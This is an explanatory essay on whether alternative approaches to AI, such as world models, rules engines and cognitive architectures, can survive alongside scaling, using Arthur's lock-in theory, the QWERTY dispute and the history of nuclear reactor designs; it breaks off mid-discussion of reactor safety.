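# Whether alternative approaches to building AI can persist alongside scaling

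## What counts as an alternative, and what counts as survival

Researchers have tried many ways of building artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, meaning computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation or diagnosing an illness. The dominant approach since about 2020 has been scaling, in which developers train a general learning program on as much data, with as much computing power, as they can afford. Other methods remain, some older than scaling and some newer, and their supporters hope that they will turn out safer or cheaper, or at least closer to the way people think. Whether these methods can last alongside scaling, which draws most of the money and talent, depends largely on economics and history, but also on what one means by "alternative" and "last", since both words can be defined in several ways.

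### How developers build a scaled system

The leading systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units called neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, which is a number called a weight, or parameter. A large model has hundreds of billions of these weights. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the rival methods from the news site Transformer, calls them "numerical knobs".

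A large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Training adjusts those weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares those probabilities with the token that really came next, and an algorithm shifts each weight a tiny amount in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The network picks up any grammar and facts it has through this process, without anyone writing them in. They end up spread across the weights, which is why people find these systems so hard to interpret.

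This stage is called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Most such models use the same network design, the transformer (not to be confused with the news site of the same name), which weighs which words in a passage matter most to its meaning.

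Computation, or "compute", means the arithmetic that all this takes and, loosely, the chips that do it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a hundred million billion billion) in 2025, according to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

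### The scaling approach and its edges

A useful definition of this way of working comes from a safety plan. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, might prevent severe harm from systems that match highly skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. To plan at all, they had to assume something about how developers would build those systems. So they pinned down "the current paradigm" as a set of techniques that build on three ideas:

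- More computation and more data make systems more capable.
- Learning and search turn the computation and data into ability. Learning is training, as above; search means working through many candidate moves or answers and keeping the best.
- Better algorithms get more out of each unit of computation and data.

The scaling approach is AI development that rests on all of these ideas. Its pace is unusual. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while mobile phone adoption at its fastest doubled each year. Ten years of fourfold growth multiplies computation by about a million.

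The definition is also very wide. None of the three ideas mentions text, transformers or even neural networks, although Shah and colleagues give language models as a leading case. They also include in the paradigm the software tools that a model can call and the agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) that developers build around it. Their only examples of something outside the paradigm are systems that barely learn and "mind uploading", the hypothetical copying of human minds into software.

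Shah and colleagues knew of no rival to the current paradigm, mature or nascent, that came close to competing with it, partly because they define the paradigm so broadly. If a new kind of network overtook LLMs in 2028 while training on just as many chips, their definition would count it as part of the same paradigm. That makes sense for a safety team that wants to know which changes would wreck its plans, but a looser test of what counts as an alternative is more helpful for judging whether different ideas about AI can survive. An alternative approach is a way of building AI that rejects or limits at least one part of the scaling approach, such as its size, its reliance on learning or its opacity.

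### What the alternatives reject

Some alternatives change only the architecture, the internal design of the network. A state-space model carries forward a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, as a transformer does. A world model predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action, rather than predicting text as an LLM does. Its best-known advocate, Yann LeCun, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start the company AMI Labs in Paris. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), discards most of the detail in an image or a sentence and predicts only a compressed version of what comes next.

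Other researchers object to the amount of data that scaling uses. Data-efficient learning aims to build systems that learn a skill from roughly as much experience as a person needs. A reporter for the publication Transformer had to complete 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida driving licence, while the software behind Waymo's driverless taxis has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones.

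Hand-written symbolic systems use little or no learning. Programmers write knowledge as explicit rules, and the computer draws conclusions from them by logic. In the 1970s, for example, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Anyone can read such a rule and dispute it, but the systems struggle with cases that don't fit their rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that symbolic language systems failed on idiom and ambiguity, and that people had to add exceptions by hand, which proved feasible only for the smallest problems. Neural models handle this variety better, but they are black boxes and need large amounts of data and computation.

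Another family of alternatives tries to avoid that opacity with designs that people can understand or verify. The builders want to be able to inspect the parts, or to prove beforehand that the system will stay within certain limits. Many proposals for safer AI are of this kind.

A few approaches fit under more than one of these headings. GESDA's *Alternative AI*, a briefing from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, covers several of them. Neurosymbolic AI combines statistical learning with structured knowledge. Causal AI tries to identify cause and effect, whereas ordinary deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) finds correlations. Bayesian AI uses probability theory to track uncertainty and keep learning.

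### Where an alternative stops being one

Calling a system a world model is little help in deciding whether it counts as an alternative to scaling. AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026) quotes an essay in which Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the start-up World Labs, counts the term among the "most overloaded" in AI. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that JEPA and similar general-purpose designs train on millions of hours of video. PlaNet, which learns a model of its surroundings while acting in them, was about 50 times as data-efficient as methods without one, though systems of its type transfer poorly to anything unlike their training. Someone who objects to scaling because it needs so much data therefore has a reason to favor PlaNet but also a reason to object to JEPA.

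Systems that share the label also differ in whether they are readable. When an environment has fixed rules, as in a game or a software interface, developers can write the world model as ordinary program code that anyone can rerun and check. For open-ended domains such as everyday common sense, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) recommends using an LLM, which is a black box, as the world model.

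Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, goes further and argues that an LLM is already a world model, though a degenerate one. Its world is the set of all token sequences, and its only action is to add one more token. Relaxing these restrictions step by step (predicting several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then a compressed internal state) leads to JEPA with no sharp boundary along the way. This is an opinion paper, and it leaves two hard questions open. One is where to get the data, since recordings of environments with every action labelled are far scarcer than text. The other is whether the transformer will carry over to predicting continuous states, which nobody knows. So even if LLMs and JEPA differ mathematically only in degree, a company moving from one to the other may still have to collect or invent a great deal.

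Many of the dissenters also keep the expensive part of scaling, the large computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". LeCun's complaint that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" is about one product of the scaling approach. If his company succeeds, people who equate scaling with ever larger LLMs will say that an alternative won, while Shah and colleagues could reasonably say that the paradigm continued. Both would be right by their own definitions, so it helps to state which part of scaling an alternative gives up and which it keeps. Hand-written rules give up nearly everything, but a state-space model gives up very little, so its success would be weak evidence that a really different kind of AI can persist.

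### Five grades of survival

Survival needs similar care. An approach can lose every contest for the strongest general system and still have people who work on it, or pay for it. Five grades cover the possibilities:

- Kept in the record: papers, code or testimony remain, and someone could start again from them, but nobody is developing the approach.
- Kept by a living research community: people still extend the approach, publish on it and train newcomers.
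- Used in a niche: somebody depends on it for a real task, in a setting where it need not beat the scaling approach at everything.
- Used as a component of the dominant approach: developers of scaled systems put the technique inside their own.
- Competing at the frontier: the approach yields systems that match the best scaled ones across general tasks.

The grades run roughly from weakest to strongest, but an approach can hold more than one at once, and it may be better off in a secure niche than as a small part of someone else's system. Three hard-to-classify cases show where the boundaries lie.

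Expert systems, a large business in the 1980s, stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and kept the rules separate from the "inference engine" that applied them. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone and finds that none of the leading specialist firms exists today. Research interest declined a little later. *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) reports that expert systems peaked at 17.42% of machine-learning publications in the 1990s and then faded. The Computer History Museum (2018) recorded the pioneers discussing why so few of their companies were left. On that evidence, expert systems are part of AI's history but have not survived as an alternative.

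Yet the method is still in daily use, now under the name "rules engine". Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) explains that most modernised systems for deciding who qualifies for public benefits in US states rely on one. The engine applies coded policy rules to an applicant's data and produces a first decision, which a caseworker reviews. One of the products in use comes from IBM, which bought the firm ILOG in 2008. ILOG had started in 1987 as an expert-system company with an engine written in Lisp (BizRules, *BRE Family Tree*). Drools, an open-source engine, dates from 2001 and had a new release in April 2026. Both IBM's product and Drools grew out of Rete, an algorithm for matching rules to facts that Charles Forgy devised in the 1970s. Rete also ran one of the most famous expert systems, Digital Equipment Corporation's R1.

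This is survival in a niche. The defining parts are intact, since people still write the rules and a separate engine still applies them, but the name and the ambition to reproduce an expert are gone. Senator notes that rule processing also became a feature of Oracle's databases, but that does not make it a component of the dominant approach, because a database is not a scaled AI system. A niche can be large. In 2023 it emerged that benefits systems in 29 states had been checking health-insurance renewals by household instead of by person, and hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage. Readable rules did not prevent the mistake. Digital Government Hub also found no state that makes its eligibility rules openly available as code, so outsiders could hardly have caught it by reading them.

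Cognitive architectures are harder to classify because their main output is theory and research software. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, including its memories and its way of choosing actions, on which researchers build particular models. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, compares two prominent ones: ACT-R, whose users mainly model human behaviour, and Soar, whose users mainly try to build general AI agents. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) gives an estimate of about 300 architectures, at least a third of them active, and lists 49 active projects among those it covers. These figures are ten years old and may make the field look healthier than it is, since an active project can have very few people. Still, the field counts as a living research community even without a product, because people who know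 why earlier versions failed preserve far more of an approach than its papers do. By this standard, GESDA's forecast that alternatives will probably become "intellectual backwaters" if scaling keeps working means that they would survive as research communities.

Money alone does not change an approach's grade. In September 2026 AMI Labs was still researching and building and had disclosed no product plans or timetable, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's account of a TechCrunch report. For now LeCun's version of the world model survives in a research community, though an unusually well-financed one. World Labs already offers a product, Marble, which creates environments that users can explore.

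An older technique can also survive as a component of a larger system. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program reached superhuman strength by combining neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of a game and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The networks learned which moves deserved attention, while programmers wrote the search procedure. Chess programs had relied on tree search for decades before deep learning, and Shah and colleagues list search among the paradigm's core mechanisms. But the older way of building game programs, in which people also wrote in their own knowledge of what makes a good position, did not carry over. A technique can survive this way without the quality that made people prefer the approach. Someone who valued symbolic AI because a person could follow every step would gain little from one readable part in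 an otherwise opaque system.

A grade also applies only at one date, and it depends on continued backing. Drools has lasted 25 years with sponsorship from Red Hat, a software company that sells products based on it, and IBM joined the supporters in 2022. Even so, Apache KIE's *History* shows a gap of 15 months between feature releases while the project moved to a new foundation. AMI Labs relies on investors and has no product yet. Any answer to whether alternatives can persist alongside scaling therefore needs to specify which alternatives, at which grade of survival, for how long, and with whose support.

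## How one technology comes to exclude its rivals

An approach to AI can disappear because it works badly, or because most people happened to choose something else first and each choice made the next person more likely to follow. Economists have studied the second process since the 1980s, mostly using examples from outside AI. They start from increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. For instance, early users find faults for the makers to fix, and trained operators become easier to hire.

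The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he asked what happens when two technologies that both improve with use compete to replace an obsolete one. Arthur writes in *Increasing Returns* that four top journals rejected the paper over six years before the Economic Journal published a version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Page notes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations.

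### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Call the new technologies A and B. Each adopter keeps an old machine until it wears out, then has to choose A or B at once and stay with it. Half of the adopters, the R-type, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-type, prefer B. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract customers. With made-up numbers, the payoffs look like this:

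| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A) | 8 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of B) |
| S-adopter | 8 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A) | 10 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of B) |

Adopters know the current payoffs exactly. Only the order in which adopters arrive is left to chance, and it depends on when each one's machine happens to break down. Arthur calls such causes "small events", meaning anything too fine-grained for an observer's model to include.

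At first, R-adopters choose A and S-adopters choose B, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Now suppose nine people have chosen A and four have chosen B. The next S-adopter naturally prefers B, but would get 10 + 2 = 12 from B and 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A, and so chooses A. This widens the gap and gives every later S-adopter even more reason to choose A, so nobody chooses B from then on.

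The contest is decided once one technology leads by more than 4 adopters, because each extra adopter is worth 0.5 and the difference in taste is worth 2. The lead follows a fair random walk, which takes 25 steps on average to get five steps from its start in either direction (the average is the square of the distance). One time in sixteen, the first five arrivals are all of one type and settle the contest at once. It lasts longer if the technologies improve more slowly with adoption. In the version of Arthur's table that the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces, ten adoptions raise the payoff by 1, so the lead must exceed 20 and the average wait is 441 adoptions.

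A technology's merit can improve its chance of winning without guaranteeing that it wins. If R-adopters initially valued A at 12 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 9 before they chose it, while A would still need a lead of only 5 before S-adopters chose it. A's chance of taking the market would rise from one half to 9 in 14, or about 64%. B would still win more than a third of the time, though an observer who saw only that A had won might conclude that it had to win because people liked it so much.

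### What a reversal costs

Economists call this state lock-in, meaning that no adopter can gain any longer by switching alone, even if all of them would gain by switching together. If a government wanted B to win and offered to pay people who chose it, the payment would have to be slightly more than the figures below.

| Lead of A over B | Payment that wins an S-adopter for B | Payment that wins an R-adopter for B |
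|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 105 | 50.5 | 54.5 |

When A has just reached a lead of 5, a payment of a little over 0.5 is enough to bring the S-adopters back to B, and either technology could still win. After a hundred more adoptions, all of A, the same payment has no effect. To put B far enough ahead to win without further help, the government would have to pay 110 adopters in a row, of whichever type, to choose B. The first would get 54.5 units and each later one half a unit less than the one before, for a total of about 3,000 units. Before anyone had adopted either technology, the government could have achieved the same result by paying five adopters a total of about 5 units.

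Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favorite to support it at the outset, though that is also when people know least about which technology deserves the money. He adds that a government can't easily use subsidies to keep two such technologies in balance, as it might want to do with road and rail freight. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind achieves nothing, and a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the other.

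### When the worse technology wins

In the example so far, neither technology is better overall, because each suits half of the adopters. Chance determines which one wins, but the outcome does no obvious harm to society. To show that a market can settle on the worse option, Arthur considered adopters who are all alike.

Suppose technology A gives each adopter a benefit of 10 + 0.2*n* and technology B gives 8 + 0.5*n*, where *n* is the number of people who have already chosen that technology. The first adopter compares 10 with 8 and chooses A. The second compares 10.2 with 8 and also chooses A, and A's advantage grows with each further adopter. But if everyone had chosen B, each adopter from the eighth onwards would have received more than if everyone had chosen A (11.5 against 11.4 for the eighth). The first hundred adopters would have received 3,275 units in total instead of 1,990.

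Each person in this example takes the better of the two available options, and the hundred-and-first would be foolish to give up 30 units from A for the 8 that an early adopter of B receives. The first few adopters of B would have to accept a loss for the benefit of later adopters, and they have no way to charge them for it. Chance plays no part, since A wins every time. So evidence that luck decided a contest doesn't show that the result was bad, or vice versa.

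Arthur lists four properties that markets with increasing returns can have:

- Potential inefficiency: the market may settle on an option that pays less than the one it left behind.
- Inflexibility: after lock-in, a small tax or subsidy has no effect on anyone's choice.
- Unpredictability: someone who knows every preference and payoff still can't forecast the market shares.
- Non-ergodicity: early accidents don't average out over time, so different histories lead to different final shares.

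A technology does not exclude its rivals if its returns diminish as it spreads. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep a share of the market. With constant returns, R-adopters always choose technology A and S-adopters always choose technology B, and each technology's share settles at half regardless of the order in which adopters arrive.

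Increasing returns don't guarantee exclusion either, because they must keep growing until they outweigh the differences between adopters. Suppose that in the first example the benefit from earlier adoptions stops at 1.5. An R-adopter then gets at least 10 from A and at most 9.5 from B, so R-adopters never switch, however popular B becomes, and both technologies last. Arthur's historical example is cotton spinning, in which two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers differed in the cotton they could get. An alternative approach to AI could survive in the same kind of niche without ever catching up, if it had users whose requirements the popular option couldn't meet even after everyone else had helped to improve that option.

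Adopters in Arthur's basic model look only at past choices, but the value of a common standard also depends on what other people choose later, so a technology can win because people expect it to. Arthur's 1989 article concludes that even rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

### Why a wise planner can also abandon the better option

In Arthur's model, adopters know the returns to each technology when they choose. But developers of a new technology usually have to try it to learn its returns, which is another reason a good technology can lose out. Cowan (1991) studied this problem in *Tortoises and Hares*. In that model, which is also the subject of the thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a central authority chooses one technology to use in each period. Using a technology improves it and reveals something about how good it is.

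Statisticians call this sort of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can learn about each one only by playing it, and can play only one machine at a time.

A simple example includes learning but not improvement. An established method succeeds in 50% of projects. A new one succeeds in either 60% or 40%, and the planner considers both equally likely. A planner who cares only about the next project will drop the new method as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Even if the method's true success rate is 60%, this will happen two times in three. A more patient planner might wait until failures outnumber successes by five, because a better method would help in every later project. That reduces the chance of abandoning a good method to about 13%. When this planner does give up, there is still about a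 12% chance that the new method was better, and nobody will find out because no one is using it any more.

More patience lowers the risk further but wastes more projects when the new method is bad. If the planner values success now somewhat more than success later, there's a point at which quitting is the right decision. The surviving method then keeps improving through use, which makes the decision harder to undo.

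Cowan found that central control raises the expected value of the whole process, because a planner counts what an experiment teaches later users and a private adopter has little reason to. Even under central control, one technology comes to dominate, and it may not be the best. A better-informed or less selfish decision-maker would reduce the problem but not remove it. A field's neglect of a method after a few poor results is weak evidence about how the method would do with more work.

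### Three degrees of path dependence

All of these are cases of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (David, 2000) defines the term more exactly for random processes: a process is path dependent if the probabilities of its long-run outcomes change as a result of its own history. One example is a random walk that can end in either of two traps. Neither trap has to be a bad outcome for the definition to apply.

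The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that writers on the subject often slide from this modest claim to a much stronger one. To keep the claims apart, Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice persists and does no harm. Some early clocks, such as one from 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise. That convention died out after about 1550, and it's hard to see who lost by it.
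- Second-degree path dependence: people regret the choice in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence: a better path was known and feasible, its benefits exceeded all the costs of taking it, and people still didn't take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only third-degree cases as market failures, and they consider such cases very unlikely. In the example where everyone chooses A although B would pay more in the long run, the choice is bad luck if nobody knows how B's payoffs will grow, but anyone who does know can make money. An owner of B could pay the first few adopters about 5 units in total to choose it, and the rest would then choose it without being paid. Across a hundred adopters, B creates 1,285 units more than A, so the owner could recover the 5 units many times over by charging later adopters. A's owner could also offer discounts,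 but has less to gain and so can't afford to bid as much.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that if payoffs depend on the number of earlier adopters, everyone should want to let others go first. Arthur rules this out by assuming that people's old machines break down and force them to choose. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that in real markets somebody has to offer early adopters an incentive. An owner of a technology who does so also has a reason to back the option with the most long-run value.

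This is a good argument about technologies that somebody owns, but Arthur's model is explicitly about technologies that are open to all. Patents only partly solve this problem, because rivals can get round a patent on one narrow design, while a patent on a whole technology stops other people from exploring it. The argument also depends on the owner seeing far enough ahead. Puffert replies that the cases in the literature typically involve imperfect foresight, so a worse technology can become standard while both buyers and suppliers still believe it's better. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, that would be a second-degree case, but it would still leave everyone with the worse technology.

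### The dispute over QWERTY

Much of this argument has been about typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why English-language keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington then put the machine into production. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs that didn't need the layout were coming onto the market. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by about 1905 the main rival manufacturers were offering QWERTY as well.

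David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Three conditions then produced lock-in. First, typists' training had to match the machines' layout, which David calls technical interrelatedness. Second, the more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it became for an office to use it. Third, changing a machine's keys was cheap but unlearning a layout was hard, so manufacturers adapted their machines to typists.

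Besides explaining how QWERTY won, David claimed that the industry had settled on the "wrong system". His evidence was the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and a colleague designed in the 1930s to reduce finger movement. David cited US Navy experiments in which the Dvorak layout's extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the rival Dvorak keyboard. Their article for Reason magazine, *Typing Errors*, also discusses a 1944 Navy study that favored Dvorak. In that study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while 18 typists given further training on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the report used single first and last tests to measure the Dvorak group's gain, and averages of the first four and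 last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The study also gives no aptitude scores for the QWERTY typists, so readers can't tell whether the groups were comparable. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards, the Navy experiment was run by Dvorak, who owned the patent.

Strong's own test, for the US General Services Administration in 1956, favored QWERTY instead. Ten typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of matching skill who trained alongside them. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, so results from other studies are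 a useful check. Six typists at Western Electric in 1973 were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of retraining. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists had regained 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, avoided the retraining problem by simulating expert typing on a computer, and found Dvorak about 5% faster.

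If 5% is roughly right, the Navy's ten-day figure is far too optimistic. Someone who spends 100 hours retraining and then types 5% faster needs about 2,000 hours of typing to get the time back, which takes more than five years at an hour a day. A beginner who knows neither layout could get the 5% without the extra 100 hours, so QWERTY may still have been slightly the wrong choice in the 1890s, but the loss would be far smaller than the waste that made the story famous.

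The evidence about how QWERTY won is less one-sided. Liebowitz and Margolis found that typing contests were common in the late 1880s and that QWERTY didn't always win. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. Rival keyboards clearly had a chance to prove themselves. But David's account depends on who trained the typists, because a fast keyboard was little use to an office that couldn't find people who knew how to type on it. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis suggest suppliers could have taught their own layouts to new offices, but don't show that suppliers did so in the years when QWERTY took over. David does show that independent schools and manuals were teaching QWERTY.

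In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) answers the critics mainly by disputing their method. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why, if a better keyboard exists, an insurance company with 3,000 typists hasn't found it profitable to adopt it. David considers this argument circular, because it assumes that markets correct any failure and then treats the lack of a correction as proof that there was no failure. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what other firms and typists have already done, may not be the one that would have been best for all of them. David also asks why only those who doubt that a market result is efficient should have to supply numbers. Measuring the loss would require simulating a history that never happened, and the defenders of the result haven't done that either.

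I think David is right about the circularity, but the reply does nothing to repair the Navy study.

 QWERTY remains a plausible case of an early accident that lasted, and a poor case of a costly one.

Laboratory evidence hasn't settled the wider question. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose repeatedly between competing products and found no lock-in to an inferior one. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Bozzo (2009) objects that the experiment didn't include the kind of increasing returns David had described. If so, the experiment barely tests David's theory.

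### What a charge of harmful lock-in must prove

The argument that scaling has locked out a better way of building AI contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Returns to adoption must increase enough to outweigh the differences between users. Checking this for AI means looking at chips, software and investment, for example. The field must also have been able to settle on more than one approach. David's test is to find a moment when several paths were open, each of which would have sustained itself once taken. The choice between them must then have depended on something other than the long-run consequences that people now care about. If scaling would have won from any plausible starting point, its dominance isn't path dependent, even if it is hard to dislodge.

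A technology can exclude its rivals without causing harm. David writes in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A critic has to show that the excluded approach would have done better with comparable time and money, and can't simply assume that it would have improved faster. Comparing the two approaches as they stand today is unfair to the one that nobody developed, just as comparing 30 units with 8 hides the fact that B was the better long-run choice.

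The last requirement depends on what the critic wants to conclude. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, judges one defence of David by Liebowitz and Margolis's full standard, which requires that the outcome be regrettable afterwards and that people could have remedied it beforehand. That's the right standard for blaming the people who chose, or for saying that a market wasted an opportunity that was visible at the time. A case for funding alternatives now needs only a reasonable chance that the neglected approach is better, and an expected gain from testing it that exceeds the cost of the test.

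## Viable technologies that lost

The rival keyboard in the QWERTY dispute is perhaps 5% faster, so the outcome matters little. Nuclear reactors, machine tools and cars are harder tests of Arthur's theory. In these industries, people spent large sums on the losing technology, and it worked, at least for some uses.

### How a submarine engine became the standard power station

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which split other atoms. Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away. These two materials largely define the design. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both jobs. A heavy-water reactor uses water that contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons. A gas-graphite reactor slows the neutrons with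 solid graphite and cools the core with a gas such as carbon dioxide. *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a history on the blog Soft Machines, explains that ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which takes a large and costly plant to make. Heavy-water reactors and the early gas-graphite ones could run on natural uranium.

Light-water reactors now dominate the nuclear industry, but *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) shows that the choice of design was once open. In 1955 specialists judged about 100 designs not obviously impractical, and in 1958 they were still seriously considering about a dozen. Cost estimates were little help in choosing. Theodore Stern's 1954 survey put electricity at 6.4 mills (tenths of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour from a boiling-water reactor and 6.8 from a pressurised-water reactor, the two main kinds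 of light-water reactor. The fast breeder, which has no moderator and can make more fuel than it uses, was estimated at 6.5. The highest estimate, 10.3, was for a graphite reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. He was right to be cautious, since the fast breeder failed commercially.

The US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water for months. Its reactor had to be compact and reliable, and needing enriched uranium was no problem for a military buyer. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, had engineers develop both a pressurised-water reactor and a sodium-cooled one, and both went to sea. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, recounts that the sodium reactor in the USS Seawolf offered better performance on paper but was less reliable, so the navy settled on pressurised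 water. This was a fair test of light-water reactors, but only for use in submarines.

The naval reactor became the basis for civilian power stations because the American government was in a hurry. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the government came to treat civilian nuclear power as another race. President Eisenhower promised peaceful uses of the atom in 1953, and adapting Rickover's work was the fastest way to deliver one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for reactors, wanted more research first but lost the argument. Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957. It was essentially a naval reactor on land, and its electricity was far too expensive to compete, but building it made Westinghouse a supplier of power stations. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and Westinghouse and General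 Electric had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

The two firms then sold plants at a fixed price and promised to cover any extra costs. In 1963 General Electric announced one at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, that would produce electricity for 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. Between 1962 and 1965 American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations. Both companies lost heavily on their fixed-price plants, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), but the actual costs of full-scale plants became known only after utilities had ordered most of the reactors the country ended up with. Manufacturers also enlarged the design much faster than they could learn from it. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while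 the average new order was for 926.

Europe also adopted light-water reactors, for similar reasons. Britain and France had gas-graphite reactors of their own, but American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types that the United States had tested. According to Cowan, European buyers then saw the rush of American orders as proof of a breakthrough, and American utilities were reassured when Europeans gave up their own technology for light water.

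Cowan also cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that what builders learned from finishing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and that finishing the second cut it by another 4%. If a rival would be 10% cheaper than light water given equal experience, its first plant would cost 90 where the first light-water plant cost 100. But after two light-water plants, the next one would cost about 84, so no utility would have a reason to try the rival first, just as in Arthur's model. The gain from each extra plant shrinks quickly, though, so a government willing to pay for two or three rival plants could have closed most of the gap. Learning can explain why utilities copied each other, but explaining why most governments went along also requires the Cold War, the subsidies and the mistaken belief that cheap nuclear electricity had already arrived.

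### Whether light water was the wrong choice

The case against light water is partly about safety. If the cooling water stops flowing, operators can shut down the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which can melt. Fuel melted this way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A gas-graphite core gives operators more time because it is less compact and its large mass of graphite absorbs heat. Its gas coolant also can't boil away. Canada's heavy-water design sends the coolant through hundreds of separate tubes instead of one large pressure vessel, so a single break does less damage. The cool heavy water around the tubes also absorbs heat in an emergency.

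These advantages come from particular combinations of materials, not from graphite or heavy water alone. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl also had a graphite moderator, but it used ordinary water as its coolant. When that water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the chain reaction sped up, which led to the worst nuclear accident so far.

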